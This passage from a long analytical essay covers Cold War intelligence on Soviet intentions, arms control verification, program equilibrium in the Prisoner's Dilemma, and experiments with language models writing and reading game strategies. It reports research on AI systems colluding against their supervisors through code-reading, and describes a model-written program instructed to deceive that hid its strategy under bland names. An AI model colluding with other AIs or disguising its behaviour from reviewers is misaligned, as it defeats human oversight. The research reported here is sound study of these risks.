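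Pipes and his colleagues objected that the official analysts counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did. Team B relied more on Soviet military writings and Russian history. It concluded that Soviet leaders did not accept a stable balance and sought the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

The complaint about method was reasonable, since the number of missiles a country has does not reveal what it wants them for. But Team B's own method made its conclusion hard to refute. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one that nobody had noticed. Some of its weapons forecasts also proved much too high. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the arms control scholar Anne Cahn later pointed out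 that this was about twice as many as the Soviet Union had by then. Team B may still have been right about Soviet aims, but these errors show that its suspicions had affected its estimates of things that people could count.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) provides the most systematic evidence about how governments guessed at each other's intentions. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany, the Carter administration, and Reagan's second term. She studied which evidence people used and did not try to establish whether their guesses were right.

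Intelligence agencies mostly inferred intentions from military strength. American agencies disagreed about Soviet aims in the late 1970s, but those that thought the Soviet Union was stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo argues that the agencies relied on what they knew best, since they spent most of their effort tracking weapons. George Tenet, a later CIA director, admitted that intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". The reasoning was sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

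Political leaders paid more attention to what the other side did, and to their own impressions of its leaders. In early 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention Soviet military strength. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia that year, Brzezinski saw part of a larger plan, while the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw only opportunism. Carter accepted Brzezinski's view after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vance still thought the main Soviet motive was defensive.

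Carter had met Brezhnev six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and felt personally deceived. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in 1938 and believed he would keep his word. Reagan came to trust the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev over four summits. Reagan and Chamberlain both relied on much the same method, judging a leader by meeting him. Reagan's better result is weak evidence for that method, because it misled Chamberlain disastrously.

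### How alarmed was Moscow in November 1983?

Soviet intelligence had the same difficulty with Western intentions. In the early 1980s the KGB and its allies worked on RYaN, a project meant to warn of a surprise strike and named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the signs the project's designers wanted to track, including unusually full car parks at government offices in Washington, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their treasures. Each of these has innocent explanations, so the designers hoped a computer could find a pattern in many of them at once.

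From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for starting a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. Many historians concluded that the world had come close to nuclear war.

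American officials disagreed about how much the Soviets had feared war. In May 1984 the intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 a board that advised the president on intelligence criticised this judgment as too relaxed. Its members thought Soviet commanders might have been seriously afraid, but admitted that it was hard to gauge how afraid they had been.

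Miles's evidence, from the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, makes it look very unlikely that Able Archer nearly led to war. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its designers settled the final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and noted that its nuclear ending was for training. The Czechoslovak military's report gave Able Archer little more than a page. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mainly with domestic matters, and Gorbachev, a member at the time, said the exercise never came up there.

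As Miles points out, the case for a near-war rests mostly on Gordievsky's recollections, which appeared in several books. Separate evidence comes from Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe during the exercise. In *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), the National Security Archive, a private research group that publishes declassified documents, highlighted a memorandum he wrote in 1989. Perroots reported that a Soviet air army had gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He had decided against raising the alert of American forces, and later thought that doing so could have been disastrous. The Archive sought the original document, but in 2024 an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release it.

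Both accounts could be largely true. A commander may prepare his aircraft against a danger he thinks unlikely, and his superiors in Moscow may think it even less likely. Miles's evidence is strongest on the political leadership, and it counts heavily against the claim that Moscow nearly struck first. But some Soviet officers may have been frightened, and historians cannot rule this out while most Soviet military and KGB files remain closed. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, warns against using American archives to fill the gap, because they show what Americans believed about Soviet fears, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Whether or not it was correct, Reagan's impression that the Soviets had feared an attack was one of his reasons for seeking better relations.

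### Can costly actions reveal peaceful aims?

The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser are more hopeful than Rosato. They argue that a state can show that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice that a hostile state would find too great. For example, it can give up weapons that are useful mainly for attack, because a state that plans to conquer its neighbours loses more by this than a state that only wants to be safe. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), published in the journal *International Security*.

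In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years and ask for nothing in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with the assault-landing and river-crossing units that an invasion of Western Europe would have needed.

How much an observer should learn from such an announcement depends on how likely a hostile state would be to make it. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that there is a 25 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful, and that a peaceful Soviet Union would make the cuts with probability 0.6. Let h be the probability that a hostile one would make them. After the cuts, the chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful is

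0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × h).

| What the observer thinks of the cuts | h | Chance of peaceful aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They would ruin a hostile state's plans | 0.1 | 67% |
| A hostile state might make them to save money | 0.4 | 33% |
| A hostile state would make them just as readily, to lull the West | 0.6 | 25% |

The numbers are only illustrative. Observers who start from the same belief and see the same cuts can therefore reach very different conclusions. American officials disagreed in much this way about Gorbachev's earlier concessions. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, insisted in 1990 that neither the INF Treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims. The intelligence agencies thought that Gorbachev wanted a pause to rebuild the Soviet economy and eventually Soviet military power.

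The timing does not fit a simple version of the costly-action theory. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had largely changed their minds by mid-1988, before the speech. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections, and the growing personal trust between the leaders. The intelligence agencies had not foreseen the troop cuts, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. American estimates of the military balance did not change until late that year, after the Soviet Union had begun making the cuts. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, the agencies were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

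Rosato replies that neither side came to trust the other. In *The End of the Cold War*, a chapter of his 2021 book on great powers' intentions, he reviews the main Soviet concessions, including the troop cuts, and finds that both governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions. In his account, the United States went on competing, and the Soviet Union stopped only because it could no longer afford to.

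He is right that Washington was not confident. Bush, by then president, began 1989 with a long review of policy towards Moscow before he would accept that much had changed. But for Kydd and Glaser's arguments to hold, costly actions need only change what a reasonable observer believes. A rise from 25 to 67 per cent would be a large change, even though it leaves a one in three chance of hostility.

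The more serious difficulty is that economic pressure may explain the cuts. If any Soviet leader would have had to save money, the cuts are weak evidence of Gorbachev's aims. Soviet leaders were already worried about their country's relative power in 1980, but the historian Mark Kramer, as Trachtenberg reports in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks none of Gorbachev's predecessors would have considered his liberalising reforms. If Kramer is right, Gorbachev's own aims made a difference, and his actions were evidence of them.

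That answer supports Kydd and Glaser on present intentions, but Rosato on future ones. The more Soviet policy depended on Gorbachev, the less his actions revealed about whoever might replace him. In August 1991 a group that included his defence minister and the head of the KGB tried to overthrow him. The coup collapsed within days, but nobody could have known in December 1988 that it would fail.

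### How treaties worked without trust

Arms control could proceed without knowing a state's intentions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitored state will cheat whenever it would benefit, and the treaty works by ensuring that it would not. American officials applied a similar standard. When the Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it.

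As a rule of thumb, detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the violation takes to produce an advantage. Suppose a secret missile programme would take six years to change the military balance. If satellites would reveal it within two years and the other side could match it in three more, the cheater gains nothing. If detection takes four years, the cheater has a year to exploit its lead. The rule applies equally whether a government always meant to cheat or changes its mind halfway through the treaty, so it covers future intentions without requiring anyone to predict them.

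Some critics think this asks too much of treaties between states with opposed aims. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that Moscow used arms control to seek advantage, and that its largest build-up of missiles able to strike American forces came after the ABM Treaty. He quotes Reagan's remark that nations arm because they mistrust each other, not the other way round. But Reagan held that view and still signed the INF Treaty. Trachtenberg is more persuasive when he complains that Washington was slow to call out Russian violations. Detecting cheating early is useless if the government that detects it will not act, and no inspection system can make a government act.

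### Which obstacles remain for an AI agent

With AI agents, the obstacle most likely to shrink is the lack of a record of intentions for inspectors to read. No file in the Kremlin contained Brezhnev's response to every possible crisis, whereas an AI agent's policy already covers crises it has never met. It may be difficult or impossible to read an agent's motives in its weights, but inspectors could at least test a copy in simulated crises, including some in which it is much stronger than its rivals. If the copy behaved as it would in a real crisis, these tests would directly show how the agent would act after a shift in power.

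Aims can still change. An agent's owner may need only hours to retrain it, replace it or give it new instructions, while the Soviet Union took years to change leaders. But the owner can also keep the weights exactly as they are, which nobody can do with a politician's mind. Other parties could therefore learn to detect a change in an agent's aims, although they had no way to detect one in a government's.

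Inspecting AI agents may barely reduce the problem of many decision-makers. An agent that negotiates for a government or a company works for people who can overrule it, and inspecting the agent does not reveal what those people will order next. Rosato's argument applies to them as it did to Brezhnev. The inspectors would also have biases. Intelligence agencies judged Soviet intentions by the missiles they knew how to count, and people who inspect AI agents may similarly rely too much on whatever their tests measure best.

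Intentions matter more for AI agents than they did for arms control because agents can act so quickly. A hidden radar took years to build, which left time to find it and object. An agent that breaks an agreement by moving money or attacking a computer network might gain its whole advantage in minutes, before anyone could respond. In such cases, the other side needs to know in advance what the agent will do.

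## Programs that read each other's code before they act

Game theorists have an exact model of agents that can check in advance what their counterparts will do, called a program game. Each player submits a computer program instead of making a move. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses a move. The players can't change their programs once the game has started.

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which A and B each choose to cooperate or defect. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

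| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other player does. Players who simply choose moves will therefore both defect and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get by cooperating. Like the two gunslingers, they can't make believable promises to each other.

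A program can contain such a promise. It can be written to cooperate only with programs that cooperate in return, and the other side's program can read that instruction before it moves. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, each able to read the others, in which no player gains by submitting a different one. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but the version played by these programs also has cooperative equilibria.

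### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 and illustrated it with a simple program. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the idea back to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

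If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If B submits something else, A's program will detect the difference and defect, so B can get at most 0. B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. The punishment comes in the same move as the cheating, so it works even if the players never meet again. It would also deter an agent that could gain its whole advantage in minutes, as long as the other side had read its code beforehand.

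The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the original program would defect against a copy that differs only by a comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. Two companies that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly get 0 each. Two neural networks that differed in one weight out of billions would also fail the test, however similarly they behaved.

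A player could give its program a list of acceptable programs, but somebody would have to judge every program on the list in advance. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues raise this objection in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They wanted a program that could work out for itself whether an unfamiliar program would cooperate.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Such proofs are possible because a program's text determines what it will do. The proof is short if the other program always cooperates. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists for a program that defects against FairBot, so FairBot never cooperates with one.

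It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. To prove that B's program will cooperate, A's program would seem to need to prove that B's program finds a proof that A's will cooperate, and so on without end. No finite proof could contain all that, so both searches should fail and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After a few minutes' discussion, around 95 per cent expected defection.

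The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Under the theorem, a proof system that can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P itself. This is surprising because one would expect a sound system to be able to prove that statement about any P, including any P it cannot prove.

Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P, each program's search will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of P, which the programs find, and they cooperate.

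The theorem avoids the endless chain with a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if there is a proof of S, then both programs cooperate". The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has a proof. Putting this together with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate.
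3. This is exactly what S states, so the first two steps have proved S.
4. Since S now has a proof, step 2 shows that both programs cooperate.

The argument requires only that each program search for proofs and act on what it finds. The two programs can therefore be written in different programming languages and, under some conditions, use different proof systems.

Real programs can't search for ever, so Critch and colleagues use a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to some maximum length. It gives the same result if the maximum is large enough. A bigger difficulty is that a program that tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order needs exponentially more time as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could try the most promising proofs first. If both began with the known proof that they cooperate, they would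 finish in a fraction of a second. But a ready-made proof fits only programs of a kind that somebody has already analysed, which brings back part of the problem with lists.

### Why trusting programs can do worse

FairBot's mirror image cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule looks friendlier than FairBot's and the program never defects against one that cooperates with it. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

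Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal. If they then open their records to each other, each may find good reason to expect the other to defect, and these expectations may lead both to defect. Before becoming transparent, an organisation should therefore adopt a rule of cooperating if it knows that the other side will.

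That advice is sensible, but the theorem gives it little support. Governments don't search for formal proofs about each other, and Barasz and colleagues warn that their results would not be straightforward to apply to governments and companies. The history of arms control suggests a simpler danger, that inspectors may find a weakness worth exploiting.

Programs can also exploit what they read. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake and propose a variant, PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. A player whose code is open to inspection is therefore safe only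 if its program responds to what it reads.

### Cooperating after a simulation

Running a program is a more direct way to find out what it will do. The simplest version of this fails when A's program and B's program run each other, because each run starts another and neither finishes.

In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a change that solves the problem. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the result. When two such programs are paired, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 0.1, the chain is ten runs long on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both programs cooperate.

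The disadvantage is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. If ε is 0.1, an unconditional defector gets 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3, which is still far less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. In general, B gives up 1 by cooperating and raises the chance that A's program cooperates by 1 − ε, which is worth 3(1 − ε) to B. B does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be as high as two thirds.

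Oesterheld later proved that his program also cooperates with FairBot, and with PrudentBot if PrudentBot's standard of proof allows for occasional random cooperation. The exact-copy program defects against all three. The ability to cooperate with different programs matters because rivals are unlikely to agree on a method in advance.

Simulation works less well with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that in a three-player game, each simulation would have to start two more with probability 1 − ε, which is an average of 2 − 2ε new simulations. If ε is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 more on average, and the number can grow without limit. To guarantee that the process ends, each player would have to cooperate without simulating the others at least half the time.

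### What binding programs could achieve

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that such commitments can support. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, study games in which each player may first bind itself to a rule that depends on the other player's rule. They prove that the equilibria of one such commitment game include every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still choose to play the original game without one. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for results that show a very wide range of outcomes to be possible in equilibrium.)

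In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player can always secure 0 by defecting. The theorem therefore allows both players to get 2, but it also allows much less equal arrangements. Suppose the two rules lead to mutual cooperation one time in three, and the rest of the time A defects while B cooperates. A then gets 8/3 (about 2.67) on average, and B gets 0. B would get no more by defecting, so it has no reason to leave. The theorem shows that a good agreement is possible, but the players still have to choose one.

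*Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, by Celik and Peters, points out that the theorem also assumes exactly two players, both with complete information, meaning that each knows what every outcome is worth to the other. The theorem therefore addresses one of Fearon's two causes of war, the inability to commit, and assumes that the other, private information, is absent. The paper cites later work that extends the idea to games without complete information.

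### Eight programs with machine-checked results

People easily make mistakes when they work out by hand what such programs will do to each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code in about two months.

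The researchers chose eight programs and worked out what happens when each one meets every other and a copy of itself. The table below shows the payoffs for four of them, with a limit on the length of the proofs that FairBot and its mirror image can consider. Each cell shows what the program on the left gets when it meets the program at the top.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | FairBot | Mirror image |
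|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Mirror image | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The result for FairBot against its mirror image settled a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. The mirror image is FairBot's code with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. The same swap turns any proof that FairBot could use into an equally long proof that the mirror image could use, so their searches for proofs either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and the mirror image would defect, but FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates.

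The table also shows why mutual defection remains an equilibrium. No program gets more than 0 against one that always defects, so a player facing such a program gains nothing by submitting a different one. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria when players can choose from all eight programs. In the first group the players always cooperate and get 2 each, and in the second they always defect and get 0. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium in which both players choose at random among three programs, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and get 1.5 on average. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit FairBot at least one time in nine.

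They then simulated populations in which programs met at random and the more successful ones became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about proof length, but under the less favourable answer about 96 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation.

The simulations are more encouraging about large populations than about a single pair of rivals. In a population of defectors, a few FairBots score 2 whenever they meet each other, and the defectors get nothing from them, so the FairBots spread. If only two states or two companies are bargaining and one submits an unconditional defector, FairBot has no one to cooperate with. The results also depend on which programs the researchers included. Cooperation is also not always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues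 study it partly because AI systems that can read each other's code might collude against the people supervising them, and they find that even partial knowledge of each other's programs can help them do so.

### The tournament of 2013

People who have written such programs for competition have had less success. In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program could read its opponent's code. Each of the 21 entries played one round against every other. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner more likely to defect than cooperate.

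Luck had a lot to do with this. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the original winner came third on average. The new leader waited nine seconds before moving, so that any program trying to simulate it would use up most of its ten-second time limit, and then defected against everything except three simple cooperators. The runner-up simulated its opponents to find a reason to cooperate, but by one reader's account it had never found one in the original tournament. The repeated runs therefore don't show that choosing at random is best or that reading code led to much cooperation.

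Several entrants blamed their poor results on the mix of programs they faced. Those who had worked hardest had prepared for other sophisticated programs and had not planned well for the simple ones they mostly met. One entry searched its opponent's code for a few words typical of complicated programs and cooperated if it found none, so it cooperated with a program that did nothing but defect. Many entrants also seemed to have little experience with the programming language. The tournament is weak evidence about what skilled programmers could do, but it shows that the ability to read code is of little use without the skill to interpret it.

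### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now have much of that skill. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested it with 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction. In one version, they replaced almost every name in the code with a meaningless string, so a model couldn't rely on a label such as "tit for tat".

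| Model | Correct with original names | Correct with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40% | 42% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 85% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 84% |

These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their scores probably underestimate what is possible now. But the test was easier than real mutual inspection. Nobody had written the 239 programs to mislead a reader, and the only question was how they would treat a harmless opponent. Anyone with the code could have answered that by running it.

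The researchers then had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, the model wrote a new program for each player after seeing the opponent's previous one, and the new programs could read each other's current code while they played. Some players had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where it helped. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and each can hurt the other by taking coins of the other's colour.

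The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many settled on versions of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Once players have a history together, they can reward and punish each other without reading code. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about single encounters, where reading code matters most.

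The players told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, the players that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive players could persist.

One player in the Coin Game tried to hide its strategy from anyone reading its code. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To disguise this, it planned to copy some of the opponent's own functions so that the program would look "harmless and familiar", and to add a decoy function that did nothing. The finished program left out the decoy but kept the prediction step, under bland names. A careful reader could still have found that step, since the program was only about 60 lines long.

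In another experiment, the researchers asked a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar but not identical ones. When paired, programs that the model had written separately cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. The instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and using tit for tat when the code was hard to judge. Two programs that followed those suggestions would have cooperated without learning anything from each other's code, so the result does not by itself show that reading code overcomes the weakness of the exact-copy rule.

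In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary English instead of code. A language model reads both players' strategies and applies one of them to decide whether that player shares a sum equally or keeps it all. Of nine strategies, sharing only with those who would share in return did best, always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the whole sum came last.

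When two players both use the winning strategy, each one's choice depends on the other's, as with two FairBots, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply here to resolve the circularity. Sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule. The model reasonably chose sharing, but another model might not always do so. Glass notes that this approach replaces the risk of not finding a proof with the risk of misreading a strategy. A FairBot defects if it can't understand an unfamiliar player, but a language model may misread that player's strategy and cooperate with a cheat.

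### Genuine code and readable code

Players in Glass's tournament could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the same model read the strategies and carried them out. All the other games here similarly assume that the code a program receives is the code that will act. If B could show A a FairBot and then run an unconditional defector, B would get 3 and A −1. A would expect this and defect, putting the two back in the gunslingers' position. Barasz and colleagues describe "the perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial part of their model.

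The other shared assumption is that the reader can work out what the code will do. This is plausible for 60 lines of a programming language, but much less so for a neural network. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that program equilibrium has remained mostly theoretical because one network can't readily interpret another's millions of weights. They suggest that agents should write their policies as ordinary code, which language models can read. That works if the code itself makes the decisions, but if it passes each hard choice to a neural network, the reader still can't tell from the code what the network will choose.

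Simulation is easier than proof because A can run a copy of B's network without understanding it. But B's network may have no built-in reason to treat a simulated A like the real one, and if it can tell them apart, A learns only how B behaves in simulations.

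## Revealing private information without exposing a weakness

Neither player in the program games described so far had anything to hide, so those games did not address Fearon's other cause of war, private information. In the strong-or-weak example, A could not tell a strong B from a weak one because both would claim to be strong. Two economists worked out in 1981 why this problem might disappear if B could prove its strength.

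### Why silence looks like weakness

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may label a box or leave it blank, but cannot label it falsely. A seller with a full box will label it, since otherwise buyers would pay only for an average one. Once the full boxes have labels, the average blank box is worth less, so the seller gains by labeling a box of 99 as well, then a box of 98, and so on. Buyers therefore end up assuming that a blank box is empty.

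Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about his product but cannot falsify it. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. In the same way, a strong B would prove its strength, and A would conclude that any silent B was weak. A would demand 0.5 from a B with proof and 0.9 from a silent one, and both types of B would accept.

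For this to work, proof must be easy to provide and check. A must also know that B could provide it, because otherwise B's silence may mean only that B has no proof. Finally, A must draw the sceptical conclusion from silence, which real people may not do. *Failure of Unravelling Theory?* (2021) reports an experiment in which researchers sent 12,301 job applications that differed in what they revealed about the applicant's degree class. The employers' responses did not support unravelling theory.

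The side with the information must also gain from revealing it. If a buyer proves exactly how much she would pay, the seller can charge her that amount. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) proves that in such cases full disclosure is only one of many equilibria, and that in others the buyer reveals part of what she knows or nothing. In the strong-or-weak example, a strong B neither gains nor loses by disclosing. Because A makes the only demand, B gets 0.5 whether it proves its strength and settles or says nothing and fights. To gain from disclosing, B would have to keep at least a little of the savings from peace.

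### A flaw that comes with the proof

Disclosure can also harm B. Suppose B can prove its strength only by letting A inspect its defences, and the inspection would reveal a flaw that raises A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. B's value from war would fall from 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A could then demand 0.8, and B would have to accept. If B discloses nothing, it gets 0.5 even if A makes the bold demand and they fight. B therefore stays silent, and A can't distinguish it from a weak B. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, war occurs half the time.

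A promise from A to settle for 0.5 and ignore any flaw it finds would not help. A can make that promise sincerely before the inspection, because war with a strong B is worth only 0.3 to it. After the inspection, war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A, so it would rather fight than take 0.5. This is the transparency–security trade-off in its simplest form. It also shows the danger of assuming that silence means guilt, as American officials did with Iraq.

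*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a country has a weak point in one of two places. A rival would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it attacks neither if it thinks both are equally likely to be the weak point. But inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also learn where the weak point was.

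The difficulty disappears if the country can show its strength and nothing else, as the scanner at the Votkinsk gate showed which missile was in a canister. This may be hard for an AI agent, because the same weights that make it a skilled negotiator may also determine which tricks work on it, and a neural network may not have separate parts that its owner could show one at a time.

### Disclosure on condition

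A and B could avoid the war if B revealed its private information only after A was bound not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study this conditional disclosure as a four-stage game in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

1. Chance gives each player a type, which is its private information. Each player knows its own type and how likely the other players' types are.
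2. Each player submits a program with two rules, one for disclosing its type and one for acting. Both rules can depend on the other players' programs.
3. The disclosure rules run. A program reveals its player's exact type to another player or reveals nothing, and it cannot reveal a false type.
4. The action rules run, using whatever the programs have disclosed.

The players can reach a good outcome if they all submit the same kind of program. Each program discloses its player's type and carries out the agreement if every other program is the agreed one. If one player has submitted something else, the others disclose their types only to each other and then punish that player. They have to hide their types from it because it might be able to escape the punishment if it knew their weaknesses.

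Under the theorem, an agreement on any outcome the players could bring about together can be an equilibrium, as long as every type of every player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it in this way. Many of these outcomes are efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse, that every equilibrium of the game meets this condition.

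In Françoise Forges's 2013 model, players' programs could make conditional commitments, but the players could not prove their types. An agreement then also has to ensure that no type gains by posing as another. This requirement is severe, and in some kinds of bargaining no efficient agreement meets it. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement because the programs act on types that the players have proved.

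In the hidden-flaw example, the two sides could agree that A takes 0.45 from a strong B and 0.85 from a weak B, and that A never uses the flaw. The table compares this agreement with the alternatives, assuming a weak B has no further flaw to expose.

| | B stays silent | B opens up with no conditions | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong B gets | 0.5, after a war | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Weak B gets | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
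| A gets on average | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If B submits a different program, A's program demands 0.9, which leaves a strong B with 0.5 and a weak B with 0.1. If A submits a different program, B's program discloses nothing, and A's average returns to 0.6. Neither side gains by leaving the agreement. A weak B would keep 0.55 if it could pass for a strong one, but it cannot disclose strength that it doesn't have.

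Unconditional openness would also prevent the war, and A would like it best, but it would leave a strong B worse off. A government or company that calls for full transparency from its rivals may therefore want an advantage over them as well as peace.

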